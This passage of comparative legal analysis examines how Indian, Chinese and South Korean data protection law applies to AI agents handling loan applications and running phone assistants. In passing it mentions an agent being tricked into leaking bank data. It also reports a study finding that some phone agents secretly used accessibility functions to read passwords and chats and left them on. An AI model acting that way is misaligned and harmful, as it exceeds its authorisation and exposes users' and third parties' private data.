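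The rules on recipients are looser, since neither section 5 nor Rule 3 requires the notice to name them. The agent's choice of a fraud-scoring company at step 4 therefore does not by itself make the notice wrong. The lender still needs a valid contract with any processor, and applicants can later ask for the identity of every company that received their data. The lender may send data abroad by default, though the government may restrict transfers to particular countries or set conditions on giving data to foreign states.

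### Reusing the profile to sell insurance

Unlike the GDPR and the LGPD, India's Act doesn't let a controller argue that a new purpose is compatible with the old one. Step 7 of the lending task therefore needs a new notice and consent, unless the lender's original notice mentioned insurance. The item on voluntarily provided data doesn't remove this requirement, because the applicant provided the data to get a loan.

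The lender could list insurance offers as a purpose in the original notice, because Rule 3 allows several purposes. But consent must be free and unconditional, so applicants should be able to refuse the insurance offers and still have their loan applications considered. A single "I agree" button for both would be hard to defend. Even a separate consent would cover only the data necessary for the offer. That might include a name, a phone number and the size of the loan, but it would not include the agent's inference that the applicant is probably getting divorced.

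Controllers must erase data once it no longer serves the specified purpose, or earlier if the person withdraws consent, unless another law requires them to keep it. For a refused applicant, the purpose ends at about the time of refusal. Yet the lender must keep the data for a year under Rule 8(3), and often for longer. India's money-laundering statute requires firms to keep transaction records for five years (Mohan, 2026, *Finance world resets for data privacy rules, faces DPDP compliance test*).

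The profile may therefore stay in the lender's systems for years while the agent has no right to use it. An agent that searches everything it can reach will find it. The lender needs access controls to separate these archives from agent memory, because the agent may not follow an instruction to ignore them. The co-founder of a compliance software company told Mohan that the largest compliance cost for big banks is changing their systems to ask for consent for each purpose, stop using data when a customer withdraws consent, and delete it on time.

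### Public data, households and the state

India's law differs most from Brazil's on public data. The Act does not apply to personal data that people have made public about themselves, or that somebody else was legally required to publish. If the applicant blogs about a gambling habit, the lender's agent may read the blog without consent. It may also read a statutory register of company directors.

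A newspaper article about the applicant is different, because the applicant did not publish it and no law obliged the newspaper to. The same is true of a friend's photograph or a leaked customer list. These all look alike in search results, so the agent would have to work out who published each item, and why, before reading further. The text also leaves open what happens to the agent's copy if the applicant later deletes the blog.

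The exemption probably does not cover the profile the agent builds from public sources. If the agent attaches a published court judgment to the wrong applicant, the judgment may be exempt, but nobody published the claim that this applicant was the debtor. That claim is the lender's own data, and the Act applies to it.

India has the usual household exemption, which protects the phone's owner in the assistant task but not the company that supplies the agent. The supplier might argue that it is only the owner's processor. That would be a strong defence in India, because the Act places almost all its duties on controllers. If the owner is exempt and the supplier is a processor, the friend with coeliac disease would have nobody to bring a complaint against.

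The supplier is better seen as a controller, since it designs the agent's memory, picks the model and decides where the data goes. It then needs a legal basis for using the friend's message, but the friend never consented or voluntarily gave it any data, and it can't rely on legitimate interest. On this reading, the supplier breaks the law whenever its agent reads a message from someone who has not consented, while if the supplier is not a controller, the Act does not regulate it. Neither result seems workable, so the government may have to settle the question by rule or exemption.

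It has wide powers to exempt. Under section 17, it can:

- free any state body from the whole Act on grounds such as security and public order;
- excuse start-ups and other chosen companies from several duties, including notice and accuracy;
- for five years after commencement, excuse any company from any provision.

State bodies also need less permission to begin with. In one illustration, a woman consents to the use of her data for a maternity benefit, and the government may then use it to check whether she qualifies for other benefits. A welfare department's agent could thus reuse data for other subsidies, which is roughly the kind of reuse that the lender's agent may not make for insurance.

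Section 17 also lifts most duties from any controller, not only the police, that uses data to prevent or detect an offence. Loan fraud is an offence, so the lender could argue that this exemption covers the fraud-scoring step. If that argument succeeded, the lender would still have to secure the data and would keep overall responsibility, but the duties on consent, accuracy and access would not apply.

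### An accuracy duty instead of a right to review

A refused applicant in India cannot demand a human decision, a review or the reasons. The closest substitute is section 8(3), which requires a controller to ensure that personal data is complete, accurate and consistent if it is likely to use the data for a decision that affects someone or to disclose it to another controller.

This duty applies whether or not a person took part in the decision, so nobody has to work out, as they would under some other laws, whether the clerk's nine seconds count as human involvement. It also covers loans approved at a bad interest rate. The wording makes no allowance for reasonable mistakes, so a lender whose agent confuses two people of the same name has breached the duty, even if the agent is right 99% of the time.

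But accurate data can still produce an unfair decision. Section 8(3) does not help if the agent correctly records where an applicant lives and gives a lower score to everyone from that neighbourhood. The section is also hard to enforce if the applicant doesn't know what went wrong. The applicant can ask for a summary of the data and of what the lender did with it, and have mistakes corrected, but the lender need not reconsider the loan. Before complaining to the Board, the applicant must go through the lender's own grievance procedure, which can take up to 90 days. Anyone who files a false or frivolous complaint also risks a penalty of up to ₹10,000.

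The government can designate a company as "significant", and can take into account the volume and sensitivity of its data and the risk to people's rights. Under Rule 13, a designated company must also carry out an impact assessment and an audit every 12 months and send the main findings to the Board. India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026) reports that a further government order has clarified the audit duty. A lender without the designation has no duty under the Act to assess its agent.

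Rule 13(3) comes closest to regulating agents directly. A significant company must exercise due diligence to verify that its technical measures, "including algorithmic software", are not likely to endanger people's rights. The rule lists the software functions it covers, such as storing, transmitting, modifying and sharing data. An agent that keeps a profile and sends a summary abroad performs several of these. The list omits making decisions. It also omits retrieving and combining data, which the Act's definition of processing includes. A company could argue that it need only check how its agent performs the listed functions, not how it makes decisions. The annual impact assessment is broader, but a lender may replace its agent's model several times between assessments.

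### Could consent managers carry permissions for agents?

India has created a new type of company, the consent manager, which runs a platform where people can give, review and withdraw consent across many services. A consent manager must act in the interests of the person giving consent, unlike the consent pop-ups on European websites, which serve the website's interests. It must be an Indian company with a net worth of at least ₹20 million, avoid conflicts of interest with the companies that want the data, and keep records of consents for at least seven years. It must not be able to read the data that passes through its platform.

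AZB & Partners' *Consent Managers under India's DPDP Act and DPDP Rules* (2026) traces consent managers to the Account Aggregator system, through which Indians already share financial data with lenders. In the Rules' example, one bank asks for a customer's bank statement through the platform, and the customer agrees and tells a second bank to send it.

That would suit step 2 of the lending task well. The agent could send a request for six months of salary payments, the applicant could approve it on a phone, and the platform would record the notice, the consent and the transfer. If the agent needed another document later, it could ask in the same way, which is quicker than exchanging emails. Withdrawals of consent would also reach the lender in a form that software can act on.

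Consent given through the platform must still meet the same conditions as any other consent, including a specific purpose, so an applicant cannot use it to approve "whatever the agent needs". The platform works only with companies that have joined, which excludes most of what an agent finds on the web. A manager cannot read the data and records only consents, notices and transfers, so it would not notice if the lender's agent used a bank statement to sell insurance.

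The Act does not address whether a personal agent may give consent through the platform on its owner's behalf. An owner who tells the agent to accept all requests from lenders has taken an affirmative action, but before seeing any notice, so the consent is hardly informed. It seems safer for the agent to explain each request and let the owner approve it. Withdrawal is easier to delegate because the Act sets no such conditions on it. The best use of agents in this system may be to review old permissions and cancel the ones their owners no longer need.

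Nobody can test this yet. Companies have been able to apply to register as consent managers since 13 November 2026, but people won't be able to act through one until May 2027, according to *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor* (Rijo, 2026).

### A regulator without members

The government is bringing the law into force in three stages. The definitions and the provisions setting up the Board took effect on 13 November 2025, and registration of consent managers followed a year later. The provisions on consent, notices, people's rights, the section 17 exemptions and penalties take effect on 13 May 2027. IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026) reported that the ministry repeated that date on 14 November 2026. The law firm King Stubb & Kasiva notes that constitutional challenges are pending before the Supreme Court, which adds some uncertainty.

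The Board has been legally established but has no chairperson or members. The ministry invited applications for a chairperson and four members in May 2026. *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (Hindustan Times, 2026) cites a ministry official as saying that the ministry had not finalised the appointments by 14 November. Prospective consent managers are therefore applying to a body with nobody to decide on their applications. Courts have also been referring litigants to the Board, according to *India's Data Protection Board* (Chaudhary, 2026).

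The board cannot rule on anything, including agents, until it has members. Even then, its main job will be to investigate breaches, issue directions and impose penalties. Any binding general rule on agents would have to come from the central government, because the Act gives it the power to make rules.

The maximum penalty is ₹250 crore, or 2.5 billion rupees (a crore is ten million), but it applies only to security failures. The limits for other breaches are lower:

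| Breach | How an agent might cause it | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate security | An outsider tricks a poorly protected agent into leaking bank feeds | ₹250 crore |
| Failure to report a data breach | The agent sends a summary to the wrong company and the lender tells nobody | ₹200 crore |
| Duties towards children | An assistant tracks what a 16-year-old does online | ₹200 crore |
| Extra duties of significant companies | The company never assesses or audits its agent | ₹150 crore |
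| Most other breaches, including consent and accuracy | The agent uses a loan profile to sell insurance | ₹50 crore |

An agent's mistake can fall into more than one row of the table. The Act's definition of a data breach includes accidental disclosure and unauthorised use that compromise confidentiality, so a badly chosen tool call could be a security failure as well as a breach of consent. The Board may impose a penalty only if the breach is "significant", and it must consider how serious the breach was and what the company did about it. The penalty amounts do not depend on turnover, and the government can double them without new legislation.

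The Board has imposed no penalties because its power to penalise these breaches starts in May 2027. For comparison, Mohan reports that the Reserve Bank of India, which supervises lenders, imposed ₹53.78 crore in penalties across 353 cases in the 2025 financial year, or about ₹1.5 million each. A lender could face a penalty nearly as large as that total for one serious consent failure.

The lender's agent is already under some constraint. Nishith Desai Associates' *A New Dawn* explains that section 43A of the Information Technology Act 2000 and its 2011 rules on sensitive data continue to apply until May 2027. The 2011 rules cover data such as bank account details, and require companies to get written consent and use the data only for the purpose they collected it for. Lenders must also follow the Reserve Bank's digital lending directions of May 2025. These require explicit prior consent and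 an audit trail, and bar lending apps from reading a borrower's files and call logs, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *SecureDApp Unveils SecureCMS to Help Indian Banks and NBFCs*, a press release from a company that sells consent software.

The older law is more generous to the applicant in one respect, because Section 43A lets people claim compensation from a company whose negligent security causes them loss. The new Act repeals that section and replaces it with penalties that go to the government.

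## China: separate consents and rules written for agents

China has a general data protection statute and, since May 2026, policy documents specifically on AI agents. The statute is strict about sharing personal data with others. For example, a lender whose agent sends an applicant's details to a foreign company may need three separate consents for that one transfer. The documents on agents set out what officials want from companies but create few duties, although a mandatory security standard is forthcoming.

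The National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of China* (2021) took effect on 1 November 2021. It covers companies abroad that offer products or services to people in China or analyse their behaviour. Its official English translation can mislead readers who know the GDPR, because it calls the controller a "personal information processor" and the processor an "entrusted party".

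### Purposes and legal bases

Article 6 requires a controller to have an explicit and reasonable purpose, use data only in ways directly related to that purpose, and collect only the minimum needed for it. The "directly related" requirement leaves less room for new purposes than the GDPR's test does.

Article 13 lists seven legal bases:

1. the person's consent;
2. a contract with the person, or staff management under lawful labour rules;
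3. a statutory duty;
4. a public health emergency or an urgent threat to life, health or property;
5. reasonable news reporting and similar work in the public interest;
6. reasonable use of information that is already public;
7. other circumstances that laws or regulations specify.

Companies have more legal bases to choose from than in India, but still no general legitimate interest basis. The lender can read the loan application under the contract basis, which covers data needed to conclude a contract. The bank feed is harder to justify because Article 28 treats financial account data as sensitive, along with data on health, religion, whereabouts and children under 14. Article 29 requires separate consent for sensitive data. The lender must also tell the applicant why it needs the data and how its use will affect them.

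For the web search at step 3, Article 27 allows reasonable use of public information unless the person expressly refuses, but the controller must first get consent if the use may significantly affect the person. A search that could lead to a refused loan seems to have such an effect. A Chinese lender's agent would therefore need consent to read an applicant's blog, which an Indian lender's agent can read freely.

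Article 14 is particularly awkward for agents because they choose the means of processing. A controller that relies on consent must get it again if the purpose, the means or the categories of data change. Suppose a notice describes the means as an AI system that checks applications against bank records and court registers. The agent could vary the order of its searches, but the controller would need new consent before the agent searched social media.

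Sacks (2026), in *China’s Agentic AI Controversy*, reports that Wang Yuan, a Chinese data law scholar, thinks controllers cannot determine the ultimate purpose of collecting data when agents act autonomously. Wang proposes a form of consent that people can adjust as the use of their data changes, but warns that too many pop-ups would make it ineffective.

The insurance offer at step 7 is a new purpose, so the lender needs fresh consent. If software picks which applicants get the offer, Article 24 also requires the lender to provide either a version that ignores their personal characteristics or an easy way to refuse.

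### Sending a summary to a foreign tool

At step 4 of the lending task, the agent sends a summary of the applicant to a fraud-scoring company abroad. The lender's duties depend on what the summary contains and what the company does with it:

| Article | When it applies | What the lender must do |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | The summary contains bank or health details | Get separate consent |
| 23 | The company also uses the data for its own purposes | Tell the applicant who the company is and what it will do with which data; get separate consent |
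| 21 | The company only returns a score | Sign a contract covering the purpose, period, means and data; supervise the company |
| 39 | The company is abroad | Give the same details as under Article 23, explain how to exercise rights against the company; get separate consent |
| 38 | The company is abroad | Pass an official security assessment, obtain certification or sign the official standard contract |
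| 55 | Any of the above | Assess the impact beforehand and keep a record |

If the company keeps summaries to improve its own product, Articles 23, 29 and 39 each require separate consent. The statute does not define "separate", but the term most naturally means that the applicant must agree to each point individually. On that reading, a single "I agree" button under a privacy policy would not be enough.

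Articles 23 and 39 both require the notice to give the recipient's name and contact details, which an Indian notice may leave out. The lender therefore has to know the recipient before the agent sends anything. An agent that picked a new scoring tool during a run would have to stop and ask the applicant for consent, so the lender would find it more practical to approve one or two tools in advance and block the rest.

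Article 21 forbids a processor to subcontract without the controller's consent, which creates a further problem for tools that call other tools. If the scoring company's own agent sends the applicant's name to an identity-checking service, the lender arguably has to approve that service too.

An applicant may refuse to let the data go abroad. Under Article 16, the lender cannot turn someone away for withholding consent unless it needs the data to provide the service. Checking for fraud is probably necessary for lending, but sending the data abroad is not if a company in China sells a comparable score. The lender would then need a domestic alternative for applicants who refuse.

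The lender could argue that it doesn't need the consents, because Article 13 waives consent where the controller relies on one of the other legal bases, and the lender needs the score to conclude the loan contract. In a 2023 case about a hotel booking, the Guangzhou Internet Court accepted that the hotel group could send a guest's data abroad without separate consent as far as the booking required it, but not for marketing. The lender's argument is weaker because a loan in China rarely depends on a foreign score, whereas a hotel abroad can't hold a room without knowing who the guest is.

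Even with every consent, the lender must meet one of the conditions in Article 38. Under March 2024 rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, a company generally needs the official security assessment once it has sent sensitive data on 10,000 people abroad in a calendar year. With 10,000 applications a month, the lender would reach that threshold by the end of January.

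If the lender chose a scoring company in China that used the data only for scoring, Articles 23, 38 and 39 would no longer apply. The lender would still need the consent for bank details, the contract and the impact assessment.

### Automated decisions and impact assessments

Article 24 requires automated decisions to be transparent and their results fair, and it bars offering people unreasonably different prices or other terms. These duties also apply to a loan granted at a high, unexplained interest rate.

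When an automated decision may significantly affect someone's rights and interests, that person can demand an explanation and refuse to let the controller decide "only through automated decision making". The right to refuse amounts to a veto, unlike Brazil's right to a later review, but the statute does not specify when people can use it. If an applicant first learns about the agent from a refusal email, the agent has already made the decision. The lender should therefore offer the choice on the application form and have staff ready to handle applications from people who opt out.

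The statute has no test for how much the clerk at step 6 must do before a decision stops being "only" automated. It also has no procedure for challenging a decision, which 牛 and 陈 (2024) criticise in *自动化决策权利对抗体系的完善*, along with the article's vague concepts. They would limit "significant impact" to substantial negative effects on a person's rights and duties. A refused loan would probably qualify, though a lender might argue that nobody has a right to a loan.

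Article 55 requires an impact assessment before automated decision-making, use of sensitive data, transfer abroad, or sharing with a processor or another controller. Unlike in the EU, the lender must do an assessment for steps 2, 4 and 6 regardless of the risk. It must also record the processing and keep the assessment and the record for at least three years. For an agent, that record would presumably include its tool calls.

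### A phone that operates other companies' apps

On 1 December 2025, TikTok's parent company ByteDance and the manufacturer ZTE launched the Nubia M153, a prototype phone with ByteDance's assistant, Doubao, built into the operating system. In the demonstration video described in Caixin's *In Depth* (2025), Doubao compared prices across rival shopping apps and booked restaurants.

Agents usually reach other services through interfaces that those services provide, but Doubao didn't need them. ZTE had given it INJECT_EVENTS, a permission that phone makers normally reserve for their own system components, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent*. The permission let Doubao read whatever was on the screen and tap buttons as if it were the phone's owner.

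According to Sacks, the phone uploaded an image of the screen to ByteDance's servers at each step of a task, and the model there worked out what to do next. ByteDance was not supposed to store the images on its servers or train models on them. Doubao remembered preferences, such as iced coffee without sugar, only if the owner turned on its memory, and it stored them on the phone. But in a widely shared video, one user showed their bank balance appearing on other devices logged in to Doubao.

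Within days, WeChat was logging out people who used the phone. WeChat's owner, Tencent, denied targeting the phone and pointed to existing security controls. Alibaba's shopping app Taobao and the payment app Alipay also blocked it. Eight of 23 major apps imposed restrictions, according to 银杏科技's *当梁汝波带着豆包手机来“敲门”* (2026). ByteDance withdrew Doubao's ability to operate WeChat and restricted its use in finance and some games.

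The security objection was serious because banks couldn't tell whether the customer or the agent had pressed a button, which made fraud harder to detect. In January 2026, Tencent's chairman, Ma Huateng, called it extremely unsafe and irresponsible to send recordings of people's screens to the cloud.

The apps also stood to lose advertising revenue, since people who order dinner through an agent don't see the adverts. Alibaba's response suggests that this mattered a lot. It blocks Doubao from its apps but lets its own assistant, Qwen, order through Taobao's delivery service, as 虎嗅网's *被半个互联网拒绝，豆包手机有解吗？* (2026) points out.

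On its second attempt, ByteDance asked app companies for permission before Doubao operated their apps. Alongside a consumer phone that went on sale on 16 September 2026, it published a protocol that let the companies allow or refuse screen control. For the first 30 days, Doubao would operate only apps that had agreed. After that, it could gradually start operating apps that had not replied, depending on their risk level, but never those that had refused. By 14 October, 155 apps had refused, 66 of them Tencent's. Most large state-owned banks were not on the list of refusals. In apps where Doubao can still shop, it leaves the payment to the phone's owner.

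Other companies avoid reading screens. The start-up StepFun's phone assistant uses only the functions that apps open to it. This persuaded nearly 100 companies to cooperate, but the delivery company Meituan opened only its errand service, not food delivery. WeChat's own assistant needs agreement from both the user and the developer of each service, and users must confirm orders and pay by hand, according to 数智前线's *微信AI，能避开豆包手机的窘境吗？* (2026).

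### When the screen shows other people's messages

ByteDance's protocol gives app companies a say, but not the people whose messages appear in their apps. In the assistant task, the phone's owner has agreed to let the agent pass the friend's diagnosis to a restaurant, but the friend has not.

Sacks sets out an argument that the phone owner's consent is enough, because the data belongs to the owner, who has told the agent to act on it. Article 72 contains the usual household exemption, so an owner who read the message and called the restaurant themselves would not break any rule.

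But the exemption covers only individuals. When the phone uploads an image of the chat, ByteDance receives the friend's health data, and Article 13 requires the friend's consent. The other legal bases don't fit, because the friend has no contract with ByteDance and a private message is not public information. Since the diagnosis is sensitive, ByteDance would need the friend's separate consent, and it has no practical way of getting it.

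ByteDance decides that the phone will upload screens and which model will read them, so it looks more like a controller, or at least a joint one, than a processor acting for the exempt owner. If so, the owner's consent is not enough once the image leaves the phone. No Chinese court or regulator appears to have ruled on this, and ByteDance could argue, as a supplier in India might, that it is only the owner's processor.

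An agent that reads chats on the phone is much easier to defend, since its supplier never receives the message. Sacks reports proposals to require this for chat logs and photo albums. The agent could also send the restaurant only what it needs, such as "a table for two, one gluten-free meal", without naming the friend or the disease. Before paying the deposit, it could pause and return control to the user, as Chen Tianhao, a professor at Tsinghua University, recommends for risky actions such as payments.

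The problem extends beyond ByteDance. Sacks also describes a study by the Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute of six phones with AI agents. Some of the agents used accessibility functions, designed for people with disabilities, to read passwords and chats without notifying the user. Some left those functions on after hailing a taxi.

### The Implementation Opinions of May 2026

On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and the government bodies responsible for economic planning and for industry issued the *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents*. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* contains a full translation. The Opinions define agents as "intelligent systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". Doubao fits this definition.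 The CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) lists phone assistants, privacy leaks and unauthorised actions among the reasons for the Opinions.

Item 6 calls for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may make alone. Users must keep the right to know what the agent decides and the final say over it, and the agent must stay within its authorisation. The document doesn't say which decisions belong in each category. When arranging a dinner, for example, the agent might compare restaurants alone and ask before booking, while the user makes the payment.

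The tiers divide power only between an agent and its user. In the lending task, the user is the lender, so under Item 6 the lender would decide how far to trust its agent, and the applicant would have to rely on Article 24 of the statute. The tiers also give no power to the friend in the assistant task.

The Opinions address permissions and personal data only in general terms, calling for research into permission management and privacy protection and for closer control over the outside tools that agents use. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where companies may use agents and apply measures such as registration, testing and recalls. For office work and entertainment, the Opinions rely mainly on self-assessment and industry rules. They also promote agents that assess risk in credit approval, so the government evidently doesn't want to keep agents out of lending.

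The official text of the Opinions doesn't support the claim in some commentaries that they became enforceable on 15 July 2026. It contains no commencement date or penalties, and its last part assigns work to government bodies. Much of it consists of things for officials to "explore", "encourage" or "study". Xinhua, the official news agency, called the document "implementation guidelines" in *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). On 15 July, officials separately published a list of registered AI services that run on phones, including the one on ByteDance's phone.

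The Opinions therefore don't bind companies by themselves. A company that ignores them breaks a rule only if another law or a mandatory standard contains the same requirement. But they show what regulators are likely to ask for next.

### Standards for agents

On 1 July 2026, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued guidelines on deploying and using agents. Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026) records that they address organisations that deploy or use agents built on large models. According to MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026), they cover the whole life of an agent, from assessment and preparation to suspension, and call for a security assessment before the agent is used. Hong Kong's privacy regulator has based a checklist on them. A lender that follows the guidelines would have to assess its agent's security before the agent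 handles any loan applications. Because the guidelines concern security, an agent that meets them can still use a bank feed unlawfully.

On 29 July, TC260 published two more drafts, one on AI browsers and one on how agents interact with tools and each other (USITO, 2026). Both belong to a series of practice guides, which TC260 describes as guidance in its *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026). Neither would be binding on its own.

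*全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (宜, 2026) reports that China's standards authority has ordered a mandatory national standard on the security of agents offered to the public. The standard, announced in July, is meant to turn broad security principles into requirements that inspectors can test, and to provide a basis for deciding which products may enter the market. The CAC is in charge of it, and the state-owned operator China Mobile is among the lead drafters. The standard would cover phone assistants but might not cover a lender's internal agent.

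Other standards may help with the problem the banks had. In *工业和信息化部：依托标准牵引智能体技术创新*, 周 (2026) describes seven national standards for connecting agents, issued in June, which cover areas including identity codes and tool calls. If Doubao identified itself with such a code, a bank could set different limits for it than for a customer. In *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布*, 曹 and 向 (2026) describe a voluntary grading guide, also from June, under which a person would check every movement of money by an agent.

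In November, 20 organisations, including Tencent and ByteDance's video platform Douyin, launched a pact that commits them to guard against unauthorised actions and privacy leaks by agents. They also promised to lower the barriers between agents "in an orderly way", according to 崔's *热点回应丨智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026). Officials are considering more registration, and the latest national plan for digital development calls for better assessment and filing of agents, according to 法治日报's *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* (2026).

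### Penalties

The CAC coordinates enforcement of the data protection statute, but other ministries and local governments also enforce it in their own fields. These regulators can inspect premises, copy records, seize equipment and order outside audits. They can also summon a company's head for a talk, often before any formal penalty.

Article 66 has two levels of penalty. For an ordinary breach, officials confiscate any illegal gains and order the company to correct the breach. They can fine the company up to ¥1 million, but only if it refuses to comply with that order. A lender that promptly fixes its agent after a first mistake may therefore pay no fine.

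For serious breaches, the maximum fine is ¥50 million or 5% of the previous year's turnover. Officials can also suspend the business or have its licence revoked. Managers and others directly responsible face fines of ¥100,000 to ¥1 million each and a possible ban from senior posts, which may make whoever approves an agent's permissions more careful.

The largest fine so far appears to be the ¥8.026 billion that the CAC imposed on the ride-hailing company Didi in July 2022, under this statute and two others on cybersecurity and data security. The CAC found, among other violations, that Didi had unlawfully collected almost 12 million screenshots from users' photo albums. Didi's app had no agent, but an assistant that uploads a screenshot at every step could quickly collect as many. The regulator does not appear to have penalised anyone over the ByteDance phone. Chinese industry contacts told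 Sacks that officials were watching how people used it before deciding how to intervene.

People can also sue. Under Article 69, a company that has infringed someone's rights must pay damages unless it proves it was not at fault. Public prosecutors and certain consumer groups can sue on behalf of many people, so a single case could cover an error that an agent repeats across 10,000 applications.

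### The state's own access

The statute applies to government bodies, but on easier terms. They don't need consent for data they require for their statutory duties, although they must stay within their legal powers and take no more than necessary. They don't have to notify people if doing so would hinder those duties, and people then also lose the right to see their data. If a government body breaks the rules, Article 68 provides for a correction order and discipline of the officials responsible, but no fine. The CAC is itself a state body and lacks the independence that the GDPR requires of European regulators.

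Agents make this gap more important. Chen warns that, for convenience, people hand a single phone agent information that used to be scattered across many apps. Police who once had to approach several companies for someone's chats, payments and travel bookings could get all three from an agent's memory or logs. ByteDance says it keeps memory on the phone and stores no screen images, which would limit what police could get from its servers, but they could still examine the phone.

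Foreign authorities have no such access, because Article 41 forbids anyone to give a foreign court or police force data stored in China without official approval. A lender that received a foreign court order for its agent's logs would have to ask the Chinese authorities for approval first. The Opinions also encourage Chinese government bodies to use agents, including to recognise abnormal behaviour and guide public opinion. The official who runs such an agent would have the final say over it.

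## South Korea: consent at every stage and a right to refuse automated decisions

South Korea's *Personal Information Protection Act* (2011, amended 2023), or PIPA, requires a controller to have a legal basis for each stage of handling data: collecting and using it, giving it to others, sending it abroad and using it for a new purpose. The accepted bases differ from stage to stage. A lender may read a loan application because the applicant asked for a loan, but that basis does not let it share the application with another company. An agent that passes data between tools can therefore need a new legal basis partway through a task.

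PIPA also gives people a right to refuse automated decisions, unless the decision rests on consent, a contract or a statute. The right sounds stronger than Brazil's right to a review, but because of these exceptions, someone denied a loan will usually get only an explanation. The regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), has argued since August 2026 that a consent-based law does not suit agents, and it is preparing a reform.

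### A legal basis for each stage

| Stage | What PIPA accepts |
|---|---|
| Collection and use (Article 15) | Consent, a statute, a public body's duties, a contract, imminent danger, the controller's legitimate interests, urgent public safety |
| Sharing with another controller (Article 17) | Consent, or the basis for collection if that was neither consent nor a contract |
| A new purpose (Article 18) | Separate consent, a statute, imminent danger, urgent public safety (public bodies have a few more) |
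| Sensitive data (Article 23) | Separate consent or a statute |
| Transfer abroad (Article 28-8) | Separate consent, a statute or treaty, outsourcing that a contract with the person requires, a certified recipient, a country the PIPC recognises |

Companies therefore have more options than in India, where most uses need consent. But a company's legitimate interests must be "manifestly superior" to the person's rights, which is a harder test than the GDPR's.

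The controller may also use or share data without consent for a purpose reasonably related to the original one. It must consider whether this disadvantages the person and whether it has taken precautions such as encryption. A lender could argue that fraud scoring is a related purpose, but a bad score can disadvantage the applicant by leading the lender to refuse the loan.

Outsourcing is easier than sharing because a controller can give data to a processor without consent if it signs a contract, names the processor publicly and supervises it. The processor needs the controller's approval before subcontracting the work. PIPA treats the processor as the controller's employee if the processor causes damage by breaking the law, so the lender may have to pay for such damage by its fraud-scoring company.

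When a company does need consent, Article 22 requires it to ask for each type of consent separately. The company may not deny someone a service for refusing a new purpose or marketing. A lender that wants to use the profile to offer insurance therefore has to ask for that specifically, and may not refuse the loan because the applicant says no.

### Counting the consents in the lending task

The count below covers only PIPA. Lenders must also follow the *Credit Information Use and Protection Act*, which covers any information needed to judge a person's credit. Where another statute sets a different rule, that rule applies instead of PIPA's.

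In step 2, the contract basis lets the lender read salary payments in the bank feed. Unlike China's statute, PIPA does not list bank data as sensitive, but it does list health data and trade union membership. If the agent also reads payments to a clinic or a union, the lender probably needs a separate consent. The lender must also be able to prove that it collected only the minimum data necessary.

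For the search in step 3, the lender would probably rely on legitimate interests, which fits a check for unpaid court judgments better than a search of old social media posts. The search query is a less obvious problem because it contains a name that the lender collected under the contract basis. If a foreign search company keeps queries for its own use, the lender has arguably shared the name for a new purpose and sent it abroad, which would require two consents. Applicants can also ask where the lender got data about them.

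**Step 4, fraud scoring abroad.** If the scoring company is only a processor, the lender can send the summary abroad without consent as long as the outsourcing is necessary for the loan contract and the lender discloses the recipient, country, data and purpose. As in China, the lender would find it harder to show necessity if it could buy a comparable score at home. If the company also keeps summaries to improve its product, the lender needs one consent for the new purpose, another for the transfer, and a third if the summary mentions the clinic.

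Whether a transfer needs its own consent also depends on the destination country. South Korea and the EU recognise each other's data protection, according to 방 (2026), in *개보위 "AI 유연 적용 규율로 전환"*, so a transfer to a scoring company in the EU should not need its own consent. 방 adds that the PIPC wants similar arrangements with countries including the UK, Japan and the US.

PIPA's definition of processing includes generating data, so it covers the agent's inferences in the step 5 profile. The lender can rely on the contract basis only while it considers the application. After a refusal, it must destroy the profile without delay unless another statute requires it to keep the data, in which case it must store the data separately. Keeping the profile in the agent's memory for possible later use would require further consent.

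| Step | With a restricted agent | Consents | With an unrestricted agent | Consents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Reads salary payments only | 0 | Also reads clinic and union payments | 1 |
| 3 | Searches through a Korean processor | 0 | Uses a foreign search company that keeps queries | 2 |
| 4 | Uses a processor that only returns a score | 0 | Sends health details to a company that keeps summaries | 3 |
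| 5 | Deletes the profile after a refusal | 0 | Keeps the profile | 1 |
| Total | | 0 | | 7 |

The seven consents cover four things: sensitive data, new purposes, transfers abroad and longer storage. A lender that knew every recipient beforehand could probably combine the consents into four questions on the application form. The lender can't do this if the agent picks the search company and the scoring tool during the run, because the consent requests must name the recipients.

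In July 2024 the PIPC imposed a penalty of about KRW 2 billion on a Chinese e-commerce company, partly for sending data overseas without consent, according to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026). PIPA has no express clause on foreign companies. To decide whether PIPA applies to one, the PIPC considers whether the company offers goods or services to people in South Korea, affects them or has an establishment there.

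### When a person may refuse an automated decision

Article 37-2 took effect on 15 March 2024. Prighter's *Rights of Data Subjects for Automated Decision* gives its full text in English. The article defines an automated decision as one that a "completely automated system" (including an AI system) makes by processing personal data. It excludes automatic decisions by administrative authorities, which fall under a different statute. According to Ius Laboris, an alliance of law firms, an automated decision means a final decision that affects someone's rights or obligations. An agent's choice of registers, or the profile it stores at step 5, would therefore not count, whereas Brazil's right of review expressly covers profiles.

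A person may refuse an automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties, unless the controller made it on the basis of consent, a statute or a contract. The right therefore applies only to decisions based on public bodies' duties, imminent danger, legitimate interests or urgent public safety. When a payment company's agent blocks an account on suspicion of fraud, for example, the account holder can refuse the decision if the company relies on legitimate interests, but not if it relies on its contract with them. This gives companies a reason to rely on a contract wherever that basis plausibly fits.

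The exceptions almost reverse the GDPR's approach, since consent and contracts are the cases in which the GDPR guarantees human intervention.

After a valid refusal, the controller must stop applying the decision or have a human reprocess the data, unless it has a compelling reason not to. Legal 500 describes a further option, excluding the data subject from automated decision-making altogether.

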